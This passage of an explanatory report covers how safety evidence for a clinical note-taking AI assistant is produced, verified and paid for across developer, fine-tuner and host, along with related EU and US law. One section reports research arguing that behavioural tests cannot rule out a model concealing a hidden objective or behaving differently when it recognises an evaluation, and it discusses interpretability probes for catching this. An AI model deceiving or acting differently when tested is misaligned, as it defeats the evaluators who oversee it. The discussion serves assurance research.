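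Outsiders can also compare behaviour. A fine-tuner can send the same prompts to both its own copy of the tuned model and the host's service, then test whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. This could reveal that the host had substituted a different model, but it might miss a change that affects only answers involving rare drug names.

Some contracts discourage such checks. Six of the nine companies restricted benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader bans on using their services to compete with them. Anthropic used a ban of the broader kind to revoke OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

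Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclosed, not whether they had secretly changed their models. They also excluded open-weight models released without a hosted service, so their figures don't directly describe the assistant's supply chain. A three-firm chain probably makes the problem worse, because more people can change the product after the test.

Even a trivial edit changes a hash, so firms also need a rule for when to test again. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log every change to a component such as a filter, update their documentation when behaviour drifts measurably, and repeat the full evaluation when a model's abilities or refusals shift beyond a set limit. They offer numerical limits only as illustrations. For the assistant, a sensible limit would apply to missed allergies and drugs rather than its general ability.

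### Following the assistant from developer to hospital

A chain of custody is a record of what each firm received, what it changed and what it passed on. For the assistant, the record starts with the developer's signed statement of the base model's hash and test results. The fine-tuner downloads the weights and recomputes the hash to confirm that it has the right model. Training the model on visit transcripts then changes the weights, so the old hash no longer matches. Comparing the two hashes does not show how much the training changed the model.

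The developer's statement still shows who made the base model and what score the developer reported for it. If the score came from an attestable audit, the attestation still proves that score. Neither document shows that the fine-tuned assistant would get the same score, or even that the fine-tuner started from that model.

The fine-tuner could prove the assistant's origin by training it inside an enclave. The enclave would sign a record linking the hashes of the base model, the training code and the transcripts to the hash of the tuned model. Schnabl and colleagues designed a similar step for compression and suggest that it could also work for fine-tuning. If the developer later found a defect in the base model, hospitals could use such records to tell which products were built on it. The tuned model would still need to be tested.

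Some fine-tuners leave the base weights unchanged and store their adjustments in a separate file, called an adapter. The assistant's behaviour depends on both files, so a matching hash for the base model could be falsely reassuring. The fine-tuner should sign the hashes of both files, along with the result of the allergy test.

Only the host can attest to what runs on its servers. Its statement should cover the weights, their precision, the standing instructions and the filters. A filter that removes drug names, as in the earlier example, would not change the model's hash. So when the firms test the whole assistant through the host's live service, the host should sign the exact configuration tested.

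If the host serves the assistant from an enclave, the hospital's software can check the attestation that comes with each note and reject any note from a different configuration. Without an enclave, the hospital has to rely on the host's word and the fine-tuner's comparisons. Even with an enclave, the attestation covers the note only until it leaves the host, so every signature would still be valid if the fine-tuner's software cut off the note's last line on the doctor's screen.

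### What a genuine result can establish

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some safety claims would remain unproven even if a developer reported every test honestly. These are claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive its users. Behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one throughout a test can leave exactly the same record as a model that never had one.

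They accept that such tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability or how biased its answers are. The allergy test is one of these. If the assistant misses none of the allergies in 300 visits, a hospital can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1%, as long as the test visits resemble its own.

The most direct reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that no safety test offers certainty. Aviation and medical-device regulators act on probabilities, and good behavioural tests could supply the same kind of evidence for AI when combined in a structured argument called a safety case. This reply is partly persuasive. If a model's deception were detectable in 1% of test conversations, the chance of missing it in 300 conversations would be only 5%. Finding no deception would then be good evidence against it, though not proof.

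Seth and Sankarapu respond that how aircraft and medical devices fail is better understood, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, adding more tests that it recognises doesn't help. The reply is therefore persuasive for missed allergies, especially if the test uses ordinary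 recordings, but much less so for deliberate deception.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. Evaluators would train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, alter parts of that activity to see what changes, and compare the model before and after safety training. In one set of experiments they cite, classifiers caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that such evidence could look more conclusive than it is. They would therefore require the three methods to agree and, if a pilot fails, narrow the claims that governments ask developers to prove. Open weights make the first two methods easier for outsiders, but the third requires an earlier version of the model that the developer may not have released.

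### Who pays for verification

Verification adds to the disclosure cost. In the earlier example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, an extra 0.05 for verification would raise the fine-tuner's disclosure threshold from 1/3 to 1/2. Even a limited-level audit would cost more than the $200,000 in extra hospital contracts assumed at the start, so no firm would buy one for the assistant alone.

Some checks are much cheaper per product than others. The developer can have its base model audited once and use the same attestation for every fine-tuner that downloads the model. The fine-tuner has to repeat its test whenever it substantially changes the tuned model. The host pays extra for every note if it serves the assistant from an enclave. At the prototype's prices, computing for 100,000 notes a year would cost $29,000, compared with $600 on an ordinary GPU. If the enclave cost only five times as much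 as the ordinary GPU, the total would be $3,000, which the host might accept if hospitals valued the attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues argue that enclaves could shift the cost of audits from regulators with few resources to AI developers, who may be best able to bear it. A large developer could afford the hardware, but one that earns nothing from the assistant has no commercial reason to buy it.

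A firm that pays its own auditor also creates a conflict of interest. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but the auditor may still worry about losing future work. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. For audits at the high level, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

Public funding avoids that conflict but can run out. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, give the example of food labels in the United States. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products in a random sample had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped using random sampling to check labels. A regulator that requires system cards but has no budget for testing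 them could likewise leave them unchecked.

Hospitals could pay for the checks, and they have the strongest interest in an honest answer. But once one hospital publishes an evaluation of the assistant, the others can read it for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

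## Choosing who discloses and sharing the cost by contract

Firms that are each waiting for another to pay for safety disclosure can agree on a contract that settles who tests, who publishes the results and who contributes to the cost. Manufacturers and retailers face a similar choice, because either can tell shoppers how good a product is. Economists have worked out when each will do so. Some of their results apply to AI, but others depend on features that AI supply chains often lack, such as a wholesale price.

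### Why a retailer may disclose more than a manufacturer

Guo (2009), in *Quality Disclosure Formats in a Distribution Channel*, compared two ways of informing consumers when one manufacturer sells through one retailer. The manufacturer can disclose quality itself, for example on a label, or leave disclosure to the retailer, which might offer free samples. Guo found that consumers learn more when the retailer discloses quality.

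This is because the manufacturer can cut the wholesale price. A retailer weighs the cost of disclosure against its profit on the extra sales, and a lower wholesale price increases that profit. The manufacturer earns less on each item but sells more, so in effect it bears part of the retailer's cost. HKUST, Guo's university in Hong Kong, notes in its summary of the paper that when the wholesale price is too high, the retailer is better off not disclosing.

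The same thing could happen with the note-taking assistant. In the earlier example, where disclosure cost 0.1, a fine-tuner with 60% of the revenue disclosed only if the assistant's safety was above 1/3. Suppose the developer also knows the safety level and can lower its 40% fee in return for publication. The two firms together gain from publishing any result above 0.2, so they can always find a fee at which the fine-tuner will publish such a result. Hospitals then pay 0.1 for an assistant with no published result, since they know its safety is below 0.2.

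If the assistant's safety is 0.25, the fine-tuner earns 0.06 by staying silent and only 0.05 by publishing at the normal 40% fee. Cutting the fee to just under 36% is enough to make publishing more profitable for the fine-tuner. The developer then earns about 0.09, compared with 0.04 if the fine-tuner stays silent.

Guo also found that when disclosure is expensive, the manufacturer may do better by committing in advance to disclose directly. The table gives the developer's average income across all safety levels in this example.

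| Disclosure cost | Only the developer can disclose | The fine-tuner discloses, with fee cuts where needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.199 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.195 |

When disclosure costs 0.2, the developer's share is too small to justify publishing any result, so it spends nothing if it is the only firm that can disclose. If the fine-tuner can disclose, the developer keeps finding products on which cutting its fee is profitable. Hospitals expect this and pay less for products without published results, so on average the cuts bring the developer no extra revenue. HKUST quotes Guo as saying that direct disclosure lets the manufacturer credibly commit to not disclosing relatively low quality.

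A hospital should be wary of a contract that allows only the developer to publish safety results. Such a clause can keep middling results private, even though it may seem to put the most experienced testers in charge.

A developer that releases its model's weights for free charges no fee, so it can't help fund a test by lowering one. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats opening a model as giving up a share of the revenue from it in return for indirect benefits, such as a better reputation. Such a developer could still pay toward a test in cash, but it might get only goodwill in return.

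Some open-weight developers do want a fee. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) quotes a licence clause that requires firms with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, if they sell the model as a service. Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported in August 2026 that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the three companies' clouds. The talks were at an early stage, but a fee of that size would be large enough to allow a substantial discount. The host would pay the fee, so the discount would help the fine-tuner only if the host passed it on.

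Whether a discount rewards disclosure also depends on the type of fee. Tsoy distinguishes fees per token, which add to a firm's costs with every sale, from flat subscriptions, which don't affect how much it produces. A lower fee per token rewards disclosure by making each new hospital contract more profitable, but a cheaper subscription leaves that profit unchanged, so the developer would have to make the discount conditional on publication. The same applies to the one-off price of fine-tuning, which the provider in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) charges separately from the price of running the tuned model.

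### Whether one firm should pay the whole cost

*Hierarchical quality disclosure in a supply chain with cost heterogeneity* (Guan and Chen, 2015) studies a manufacturer and a retailer that can each pay to disclose the product's quality. It finds that the supply chain earns more on average when one firm bears the whole cost. If the firms also share revenue, the chain can earn more than a single merged company would.

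A merged company can do worse than separate firms, even though it could copy anything they did, probably because it can't stop itself from publishing each good result. Never disclosing would earn it more on average. A firm that pays the full cost but keeps only part of the revenue publishes less often, which saves the chain money. The assistant example gives the same ranking at a disclosure cost of 0.1.

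| Who pays for disclosure | Disclosure threshold | Products disclosed | Average profit of the two firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in proportion to revenue (same result as a merged firm) | 0.2 | 80% | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuner alone, with 60% of revenue | 1/3 | 67% | 0.43 |
| Developer alone, with 40% of revenue | 0.5 | 50% | 0.45 |

When a manufacturer and a retailer each add a markup, the final price is often so high that they lose sales. Revenue sharing probably helps with this too, because a retailer that pays a percentage of its revenue, instead of a wholesale price for each item, has less reason to overcharge.

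A hospital would rank these arrangements in the opposite order, because the most profitable one leaves it without results for half of all products, compared with a fifth when the firms split the cost in proportion to revenue. Guan and Chen compare the firms' payoffs, which leave out any harm to patients. Their result is a good guide to what firms will want before they know their products' scores, but it would be a poor basis for a regulator's decision. They also found that the retail price and the chain's profits can both rise as quality falls, so a hospital can't treat a high price as evidence of safety.

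### When a good result leads to a higher fee

A downstream firm may also have reason to hide good results. Guo's *Upstream exploitation and strategic disclosure* models a firm that buys an input from a supplier to make a final product. Higher quality raises what buyers will pay, but it also makes them less likely to leave when the price goes up. The supplier can exploit this by charging more for the input, so the maker of an excellent product may earn less profit than the maker of a good one. In some equilibria, makers disclose only intermediate quality, even when disclosure is free.

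The table shows how this could affect the assistant, using invented amounts in thousands of dollars per hospital contract. The developer sets its fee after seeing whatever the fine-tuner has published. Poor and excellent results are equally likely, so a hospital that sees no result pays the average of the two prices.

| Published result | Hospital pays | Developer's fee | Fine-tuner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
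| Poor | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Good | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Excellent | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| None | 50 | 18 | 32 |

A fine-tuner with a good result publishes it, because publishing leaves it with 35 and staying quiet leaves it with 32. A fine-tuner with an excellent result would be left with only 30 if it published, so it stays quiet, and hospitals can't tell its product from a poor one.

This outcome depends on the supplier being able to raise its fee. A developer that licenses its model for free cannot do so, but a developer that sells access through its own API may be able to, and so may a host that sets its commission each year. If the weights are downloadable, the fine-tuner has some protection against the host because the fine-tuner can take its model elsewhere.

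According to *Upstream Exploitation and Strategic Disclosure*, partial disclosure can benefit buyers as well as firms. That conclusion should be applied with care when patients bear the risk. One hospital might save money because the fine-tuner hid its excellent score, while another unknowingly bought the poor assistant.

Fixing the fee before the fine-tuner runs the test would remove the reason to hide an excellent score. At a fixed fee of 18, the fine-tuner would keep 62 by publishing it. But a fixed fee doesn't always lead to more disclosure. In *Product Fit Uncertainty and Information Provision in a Distribution Channel*, Sun and Tyagi studied information about how well a product suits a particular buyer. In their model, when the product is high quality, retailers want to reveal its fit and the manufacturer does not. If the manufacturer commits to a wholesale price first, the retailers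 no longer want to reveal it either, so buyers learn less.

The assistant might work well for routine check-ups and badly for visits held through an interpreter, so how well it suits a hospital depends on the hospital's mix of visits. A fine-tuner that published separate scores for each type of visit would attract some hospitals and put off others. Even if a contract encouraged it to publish an overall score, it might prefer to leave out the breakdown.

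### Several sellers and several kinds of safety

Both of Guo's 2009 results assume one manufacturer and one retailer. In Sun and Tyagi's model, a manufacturer with a single retailer would not disclose the fit of a high-quality product, but it would if several retailers competed strongly enough. Their model has no disclosure cost, so it doesn't directly contradict Guo, but it is a reason not to apply a single-retailer result to a base model with hundreds of fine-tuners.

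Competition can also weaken the developer's reason to contribute. Suppose publishing the allergy test would bring the fine-tuner $100,000 in extra contracts, and the developer would collect 40% of that, or $40,000, as its fee. If $80,000 of that business comes from rivals that use the same base model and pay the same fee, the developer loses $32,000 in fees from them and gains only $8,000 overall. It would then refuse to contribute $10,000, even if the test could not go ahead without the money.

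However, fine-tuners may act simply because they hope to take customers from rivals. Tsoy found that competing downstream firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. If the same holds for disclosure, firms in a crowded market will need less encouragement than the threshold calculations suggest.

Some developers also sell directly to hospitals, so they compete with the fine-tuners they supply. *The Dual-channel Pricing Decision-making and Quality Information Disclosure under the Information Asymmetry* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2017) compared disclosure by a manufacturer, by a retailer and by both when the product reaches buyers through two channels. The disclosure thresholds depended partly on how strongly a price change in one channel affected sales in the other. A developer with its own note-taking product would have little reason to help pay for evidence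 that a competing assistant was safe.

The models of quality disclosure also assume that quality stays the same between manufacturer and retailer. A retailer can describe a coffee machine as accurately as its manufacturer can, but a developer's test results don't cover the tuned assistant. The choice of which firm should disclose therefore arises only for evidence that both could produce. For all other evidence, the question is who should pay the firm that can produce it.

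### Choosing a firm for each piece of evidence

The duty to disclose could go to the firm that can produce the evidence most cheaply, the firm that keeps the most revenue, or the firm that hospitals can punish. One firm fits all three descriptions for some of the evidence about the assistant, but not for all of it.

| Evidence | Cheapest producer | Most revenue at stake | Easiest for the hospital to punish | Suggested arrangement |
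|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of missed allergies | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner or host | Fine-tuner tests and publishes; its partners contribute |
| Dangerous capabilities of the base model | Developer | Developer, if it earns fees from many products | Neither partner directly; fine-tuners can switch models | Developer tests once and pays |
| Filters and settings | Host | Fine-tuner | Host | Host publishes them as part of its service |
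| Test of the whole live service | Fine-tuner and host together | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner or host | Fine-tuner runs the test, host signs the configuration, and they split the cost |

If the criteria conflict, the firm that can do the work at the lowest cost should usually do it, because a contract can move money between firms much more easily than expertise. Suppose the host kept 60% of the revenue and the fine-tuner 40%, and the allergy test would still add $100,000 in contracts. The fine-tuner could run the test for $70,000. The host would have to hire clinicians and would need $120,000. If the host ran the test because it has the most to gain, the two firms would together lose $20,000. If the fine-tuner ran it, they would together gain $30,000. The fine-tuner would receive only $40,000 of the extra revenue, leaving it $30,000 short, but the host would receive $60,000 and could cover the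 difference.

Being able to punish the fine-tuner matters mainly for keeping its reports honest. If a false score would earn the fine-tuner $60,000 and hospitals would discover the lie a quarter of the time, the penalty has to exceed $240,000 to make lying unprofitable. A small software company may not have that much money. The host could guarantee the penalty, which would give it a reason to check the score before listing the product. Hospitals could also hold back part of each payment until an outside party has checked the score. In either case, the penalty should apply only to false reporting, because penalizing honest scores that turn out to be too optimistic would discourage the fine-tuner from publishing at all.

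### What a payment clause can change

In the earlier two-firm game, disclosure added $100,000 in revenue, of which the fine-tuner kept 60%, and neither firm would pay the $70,000 cost alone. The table shows how different contracts divide the $30,000 net gain, assuming the assistant already earns $300,000 a year. It compares each firm's income with what it would earn if the fine-tuner did not disclose and the fee stayed at 40%.

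| Contract | Change for the fine-tuner if it discloses | Change for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | −$10,000 | +$40,000 |
| Developer pays $20,000 on publication | +$10,000 | +$20,000 |
| Fee falls to 25% on the new contracts only | +$5,000 | +$25,000 |
| Fee falls to 37% on all contracts, on publication | +$2,000 | +$28,000 |
| Fee falls to 25% on all contracts, with no conditions | +$50,000 | −$20,000 |
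| Each firm pays the same share of the cost as it keeps of the revenue | +$18,000 | +$12,000 |

An unconditional cut to 25% would make disclosure worthwhile for the fine-tuner, but the developer would lose too much on existing contracts to offer it. A smaller discount, given only if the fine-tuner publishes, costs the developer far less. In a similar retail setting, Li, Mariuzzo and colleagues (2017) found in *New Product Introduction and Information Strategies in Vertical Markets* that a manufacturer may discount its wholesale price to prompt a retailer to post online reviews, if competition is not too tough and consumers don't already value the product too highly. *Quality information disclosure and advertising strategy in a supply chain* (2023) found that cooperative advertising can benefit the manufacturer, the retailer and consumers when quality is high and the joint advertising works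 better than the manufacturer's own.

If two firms split the cost of disclosure in proportion to revenue, each wants to disclose exactly when the chain as a whole would gain. A firm with revenue share s gains s × (G − c), where G is the revenue added by disclosure and c is the total cost, so neither firm benefits from leaving the work to its partner. The firms still need reliable figures for revenue and costs. One person familiar with Moonshot's negotiations told Reuters that the auditing of token use, on which the revenue figures would depend, was among the unresolved issues.

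The firms should sign the clause before the fine-tuner spends anything. Suppose $50,000 of the $70,000 goes to testing. Once the fine-tuner has run the test, publishing costs only another $20,000 and earns it $60,000, so it will publish whether or not the developer contributes. The developer knows this and may refuse to pay, and a fine-tuner that expects a refusal won't run the test. In Tsoy's model, the provider at the other end of the chain faces a similar problem. It invests in safety before bargaining over fees, and may spend too little because the fees don't fully repay it.

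The payment should also not depend on a good score. A developer that paid only for a miss rate below 5% would reward the fine-tuner for choosing the best of several test runs. A better contract would specify the version of the assistant, the set of 300 recorded visits and a publication date, and would require the developer to pay for the completed test whatever the result. It would also specify who chooses the evaluator, because a developer that contributes money may expect some influence over the test.

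Firms are more likely to accept such terms when they first agree to work together, before either knows how the assistant will perform, than after they suspect a bad result. Even then, the averages in the Guan and Chen comparison suggest that they may prefer an arrangement under which less is disclosed. A large hospital group could change their minds by refusing to buy without the clause.

### What licences and listing rules ask for now

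Current terms do more to pass documents and legal risk down the chain than to pay for new evidence. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) governs a set of health models that other firms can modify, and so could apply directly to a clinical note-taking assistant. A fine-tuner that distributes a modified version, including through a hosted service, has to do the following:

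- write Google's restrictions on use into its own customer agreements and tell later users about them;
- give recipients a copy of Google's terms;
- seek approval from health regulators where the law requires it;
- mark the files it has modified.

The fine-tuner may not use the models in any way that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. Google supplies them "as is", and the fine-tuner must cover Google's losses and legal fees if its use of the models injures someone. Google's *Frequently asked questions* adds that firms deploying the models are responsible for evaluating them on their own data and tasks. Google's terms do not require anyone to publish the results.

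The fine-tuner is the right firm to test the finished product, but the terms give it no help with the cost. Its promise to cover Google's losses may also make disclosure more expensive, because a published miss rate could help an injured patient sue, and the fine-tuner might then have to pay for Google's defence as well as its own. The same promise gives it a reason to test privately and fix what it finds.

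A developer that charges no fee could instead waive the promise for fine-tuners that publish an agreed test. If the promise exposes a fine-tuner to a 1% chance of a $2 million bill, its expected cost is $20,000, so waiving it would help the fine-tuner about as much as the $20,000 payment in the table. The developer would take on that risk itself, so it would need to value the evidence or the goodwill.

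Moonshot AI's licence requires a commercial product to display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The rule would not apply to a small note-taking company, and a hospital would learn from the name only which model it is using, not how well anyone has tested it. The licence exempts use through "certified inference partners", or approved hosts. Moonshot could approve only hosts that publish their filters and numerical precision, which would cost Moonshot much less than running tests itself.

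Hosts pass on some of these terms. Databricks, which offers Moonshot's models to its own customers, bars them from removing or altering notices, licences and attribution in model cards and system cards. It also warns that the models are not intended to meet customers' regulatory or legal obligations. These terms help preserve the record of where a model came from, but a fine-tuner could comply with them and still sell an assistant that nobody had tested on clinical notes.

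A host can also set conditions before it lists a product. In *Requirements and best practices for creating machine learning products*, AWS asks sellers on its online marketplace for clear information on the inputs a product expects and the outputs it produces. Sellers of paid products may offer a free trial of 14 to 30 days. A hospital could use the trial to count the allergies a product misses, although its clinicians would have to spend time on the test. On April 30, 2026, the marketplace added security policies for software sold as a service, covering data protection, vulnerability management and incident response, according to AWS's *Document history*.

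These rules show that a host can make documentation a condition of sale and add new requirements later. A host that wanted evidence on clinical safety could require the miss rate from a named test and return part of its commission to sellers that supplied it. If the base model is free and the host keeps the 40% that went to the developer in the table, a $20,000 credit leaves both better off, the fine-tuner by $10,000 and the host by $20,000.

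Whether hosts would do this depends partly on their bargaining power. *Manufacturer quality information sharing under different channel power structures* found that a manufacturer is most likely to share quality information when it leads the supply chain and least likely when the retailer leads. Developers may therefore volunteer less information to a dominant cloud company, but that company is also better able to demand it. A small host that demanded it could lose developers to a host with easier terms.

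## Setting legal duties without shifting the work to someone else

A contract can assign safety disclosure to the right firm only if every firm signs it, whereas a law can bind firms that would refuse. But those firms' partners will adjust to the law's requirements. If legislators make the fine-tuner alone responsible for the safety of the note-taking assistant, the developer may do less safety work.

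### How a safety floor can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled this response, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2026. Their model has a "generalist", which trains a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it. These correspond to the developer and the fine-tuner, and there is no host. The game runs as follows:

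1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the base model, the finished product or both.
2. The firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to some level of safety and pays for that work.
4. The fine-tuner pays to add more safety.
5. The product earns revenue, which the firms share.

Either firm can walk away, and then both earn nothing. The full model also lets firms invest in performance, but the main result appears even when they choose only safety.

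Suppose the firms split revenue equally, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is half the square of the safety it adds. If the developer adds a and the fine-tuner adds b, then

developer's profit = (a + b)/2 − a²/2

fine-tuner's profit = (a + b)/2 − b²/2

Each extra unit of safety brings each firm half a unit of revenue, and a firm's marginal cost equals the amount of safety it has already added. Each firm therefore adds 0.5 units, the point where marginal cost matches marginal revenue. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm earns 0.375.

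Suppose a law requires the fine-tuner to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.8. Safety would then fall from 1.0 to 0.8, because the developer earns more by leaving all the safety work to the fine-tuner. If the developer adds nothing, the fine-tuner has to add the full 0.8 itself. It stays in business because it still makes a profit of 0.08. The developer spends nothing and collects 0.4, more than the 0.375 it earned before.

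The law changes what the developer loses by withdrawing. Without a floor, a developer that added nothing would have a product at 0.5 and revenue of only 0.25. With the floor, the fine-tuner has to make up much of the difference, so the developer loses only 0.1 in revenue by withdrawing and saves 0.125 in costs.

In this example, floors below 0.75 change nothing, and floors between 0.75 and 1 reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue and costs rise with the square of effort, some floor below the unregulated level will reduce safety. The range of such floors depends on the developer's share. It runs from 0.9 to 1 if the developer keeps 20% of revenue, and from about 0.61 to 1 if the developer keeps 80%.

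A developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from the assistant never had a financial reason to make the assistant safer, so it has no safety work to cut in response to a downstream rule. The danger of such cuts is greatest where the developer takes a large percentage of its customers' revenue.

### Floors for both firms

Laufer and colleagues also show that well-chosen floors for both firms can raise safety and profits together. The table applies their model to the same example.

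| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Fine-tuner adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Finished product: 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Finished product: 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Base model: 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.425 |
| Base model: 0.6; finished product: 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

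A strict downstream rule improves safety, but the developer then contributes just enough to keep the fine-tuner from quitting and takes all the profit. The third and fifth rows would look the same to a regulator that checked only the final product, but very different to a small fine-tuner.

Both firms do better in the fifth row than with no rule, but they don't choose it themselves because the fine-tuner moves last. Once the developer has added 0.6, the fine-tuner can earn slightly more (0.425) by adding 0.5 instead of the promised 0.6. That would leave the developer with 0.37, less than it earned without any agreement, so it won't take the risk. A law can hold both firms to the agreement, and so could an enforceable contract if a court could measure safety.

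In this example, the developer's floor has to exceed about 0.22 to prevent the backfire. With a floor of 0.8 for the finished product and only 0.1 for the base model, the developer would add just 0.1 and safety would still fall to 0.8. A later abstract of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* accordingly describes the problem as rules that fall "predominantly" on specialists, which covers more than just rules that exempt developers altogether.

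Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of the game in which firms chose both safety and performance, and again found harmful floors and mutually beneficial ones. These results are calculations rather than observations of firms, and they share the assumption that the regulator can measure safety and punish any shortfall.

### A model in which the floor does not backfire

Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, from October 2026, is more reassuring. It concludes that a provider still has some reason to invest in safety when only downstream firms face fines or lose reputation after an accident, since customers will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents. Tsoy puts the penalties on downstream firms because a provider doesn't fully control how its customers train and use the model.

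A minimum standard for downstream products never reduces safety in this model. A standard below what firms already achieve changes nothing. If it is higher, downstream firms have to meet it, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A minimum standard for the provider also works. Downstream firms respond by doing less safety work of their own, but total investment never falls.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost function and to their not modelling downstream competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In Tsoy's model, the developer and its customers negotiate fees after the developer has invested, taking account of what the customers will still have to spend. If a developer with half the bargaining power skimps on safety, and its customer, a fine-tuner, has to spend $20,000 more as a result, the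 developer's fee under a flat subscription would fall by about $10,000. In the Laufer model, the firms have already fixed their shares, so the fine-tuner bears the whole $20,000.

Anyone assessing a downstream rule should therefore find out how the firms set their fees. A fixed percentage of revenue is closer to the conditions under which such a rule backfires than a fee the firms renegotiate as costs change.

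Even in Tsoy's model, the provider may invest too little, because its fees don't fully repay its safety work. A subsidy could close the gap, at public expense. Very strict rules could drive the provider or its customers out of the market. Tsoy's analysis also covers only ordinary errors, such as unqualified advice, and not catastrophic risks, so it offers little guidance on a base model that could help someone build a weapon.

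### From safety work to safety disclosure

Both models concern investment in safety, not disclosure. A disclosure rule could reduce either what hospitals know or the product's safety without reducing the other.

The backfiring result would carry over to disclosure only if the developer earns something from the assistant, was willing to publish before the law existed, and knows about the fine-tuner's duty when deciding whether to publish. Most importantly, buyers must be able to accept the fine-tuner's document as a substitute for the developer's.

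The earlier two-firm game can meet these conditions with a small change. A detailed evaluation of the assistant adds $100,000 in revenue and costs $30,000, and the developer keeps 40% of revenue. The developer would gain $10,000 by publishing it if the fine-tuner published nothing. Suppose a new law requires the fine-tuner to publish a one-page summary with a single overall score, and this alone adds $60,000 in revenue. The detailed evaluation would then add only $40,000 more. The developer's share of that is $16,000 and the fine-tuner's is $24,000, so neither will pay $30,000 for the evaluation, and hospitals will get only the one-page summary.

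The law could still do some good if the firms would otherwise have waited for each other to publish. Hospitals might then have received nothing, and a one-page summary is better than that. Before setting the minimum, a legislator would need to know what firms publish voluntarily, and should be most careful where some already publish more than the proposed rule requires.

The mechanism doesn't apply to evidence that only one firm can produce. No report by the fine-tuner can replace the developer's account of its training data. A law that required the fine-tuner to supply this account would impose a duty it could not meet. The fine-tuner could only press the developer, change base models or stop selling the product.

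### What European law requires

The EU AI Act divides duties between firms that supply general-purpose models and firms that sell AI systems built on them. American state laws focus on the largest developers. The table lists the main disclosure duties relevant to the assistant and their status in December 2026.

| Rule | Firm with the duty | What it must disclose, and to whom | Status in December 2026 |
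|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model | Technical file with test results, to regulators on request; capabilities and limitations, to firms building on the model; summary of training content, to the public | In force; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to regulators; it must also test the model and reduce the risks | In force, with the same allowance for older models |
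| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Original supplier of a high-risk system that another firm modifies | Documentation, known limitations and technical access, to that other firm | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A report on each new model, to the public; serious incidents, to the state | In force since January 2026 |
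| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer above the same threshold | Safety plan, to the public; serious incidents, to the state | Starts on January 1, 2027 |

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to provide different information to different readers. A developer must record how it tested its model and what it found, but it has to give this record only to regulators who ask for it. It must give firms building on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, subject to protection for trade secrets. The public gets only a summary of the training content. A developer can therefore comply fully without showing a hospital any test scores.

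The fine-tuner may not see one either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documents for firms building on a model cover its intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data. The list omits evaluation results, though a developer may need to provide some to explain the model's limitations.

Developers of open-weight models often do not have to provide even these documents. A developer is exempt from keeping the technical file and informing firms that build on its model if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights, architecture and usage information public. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Commission applies the exemption only to licences that allow use without monetisation, so a licence that requires payment from large sellers may not qualify.

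The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, developers of such models must run and document adversarial tests, in which evaluators try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess risks at the European level and report serious incidents.

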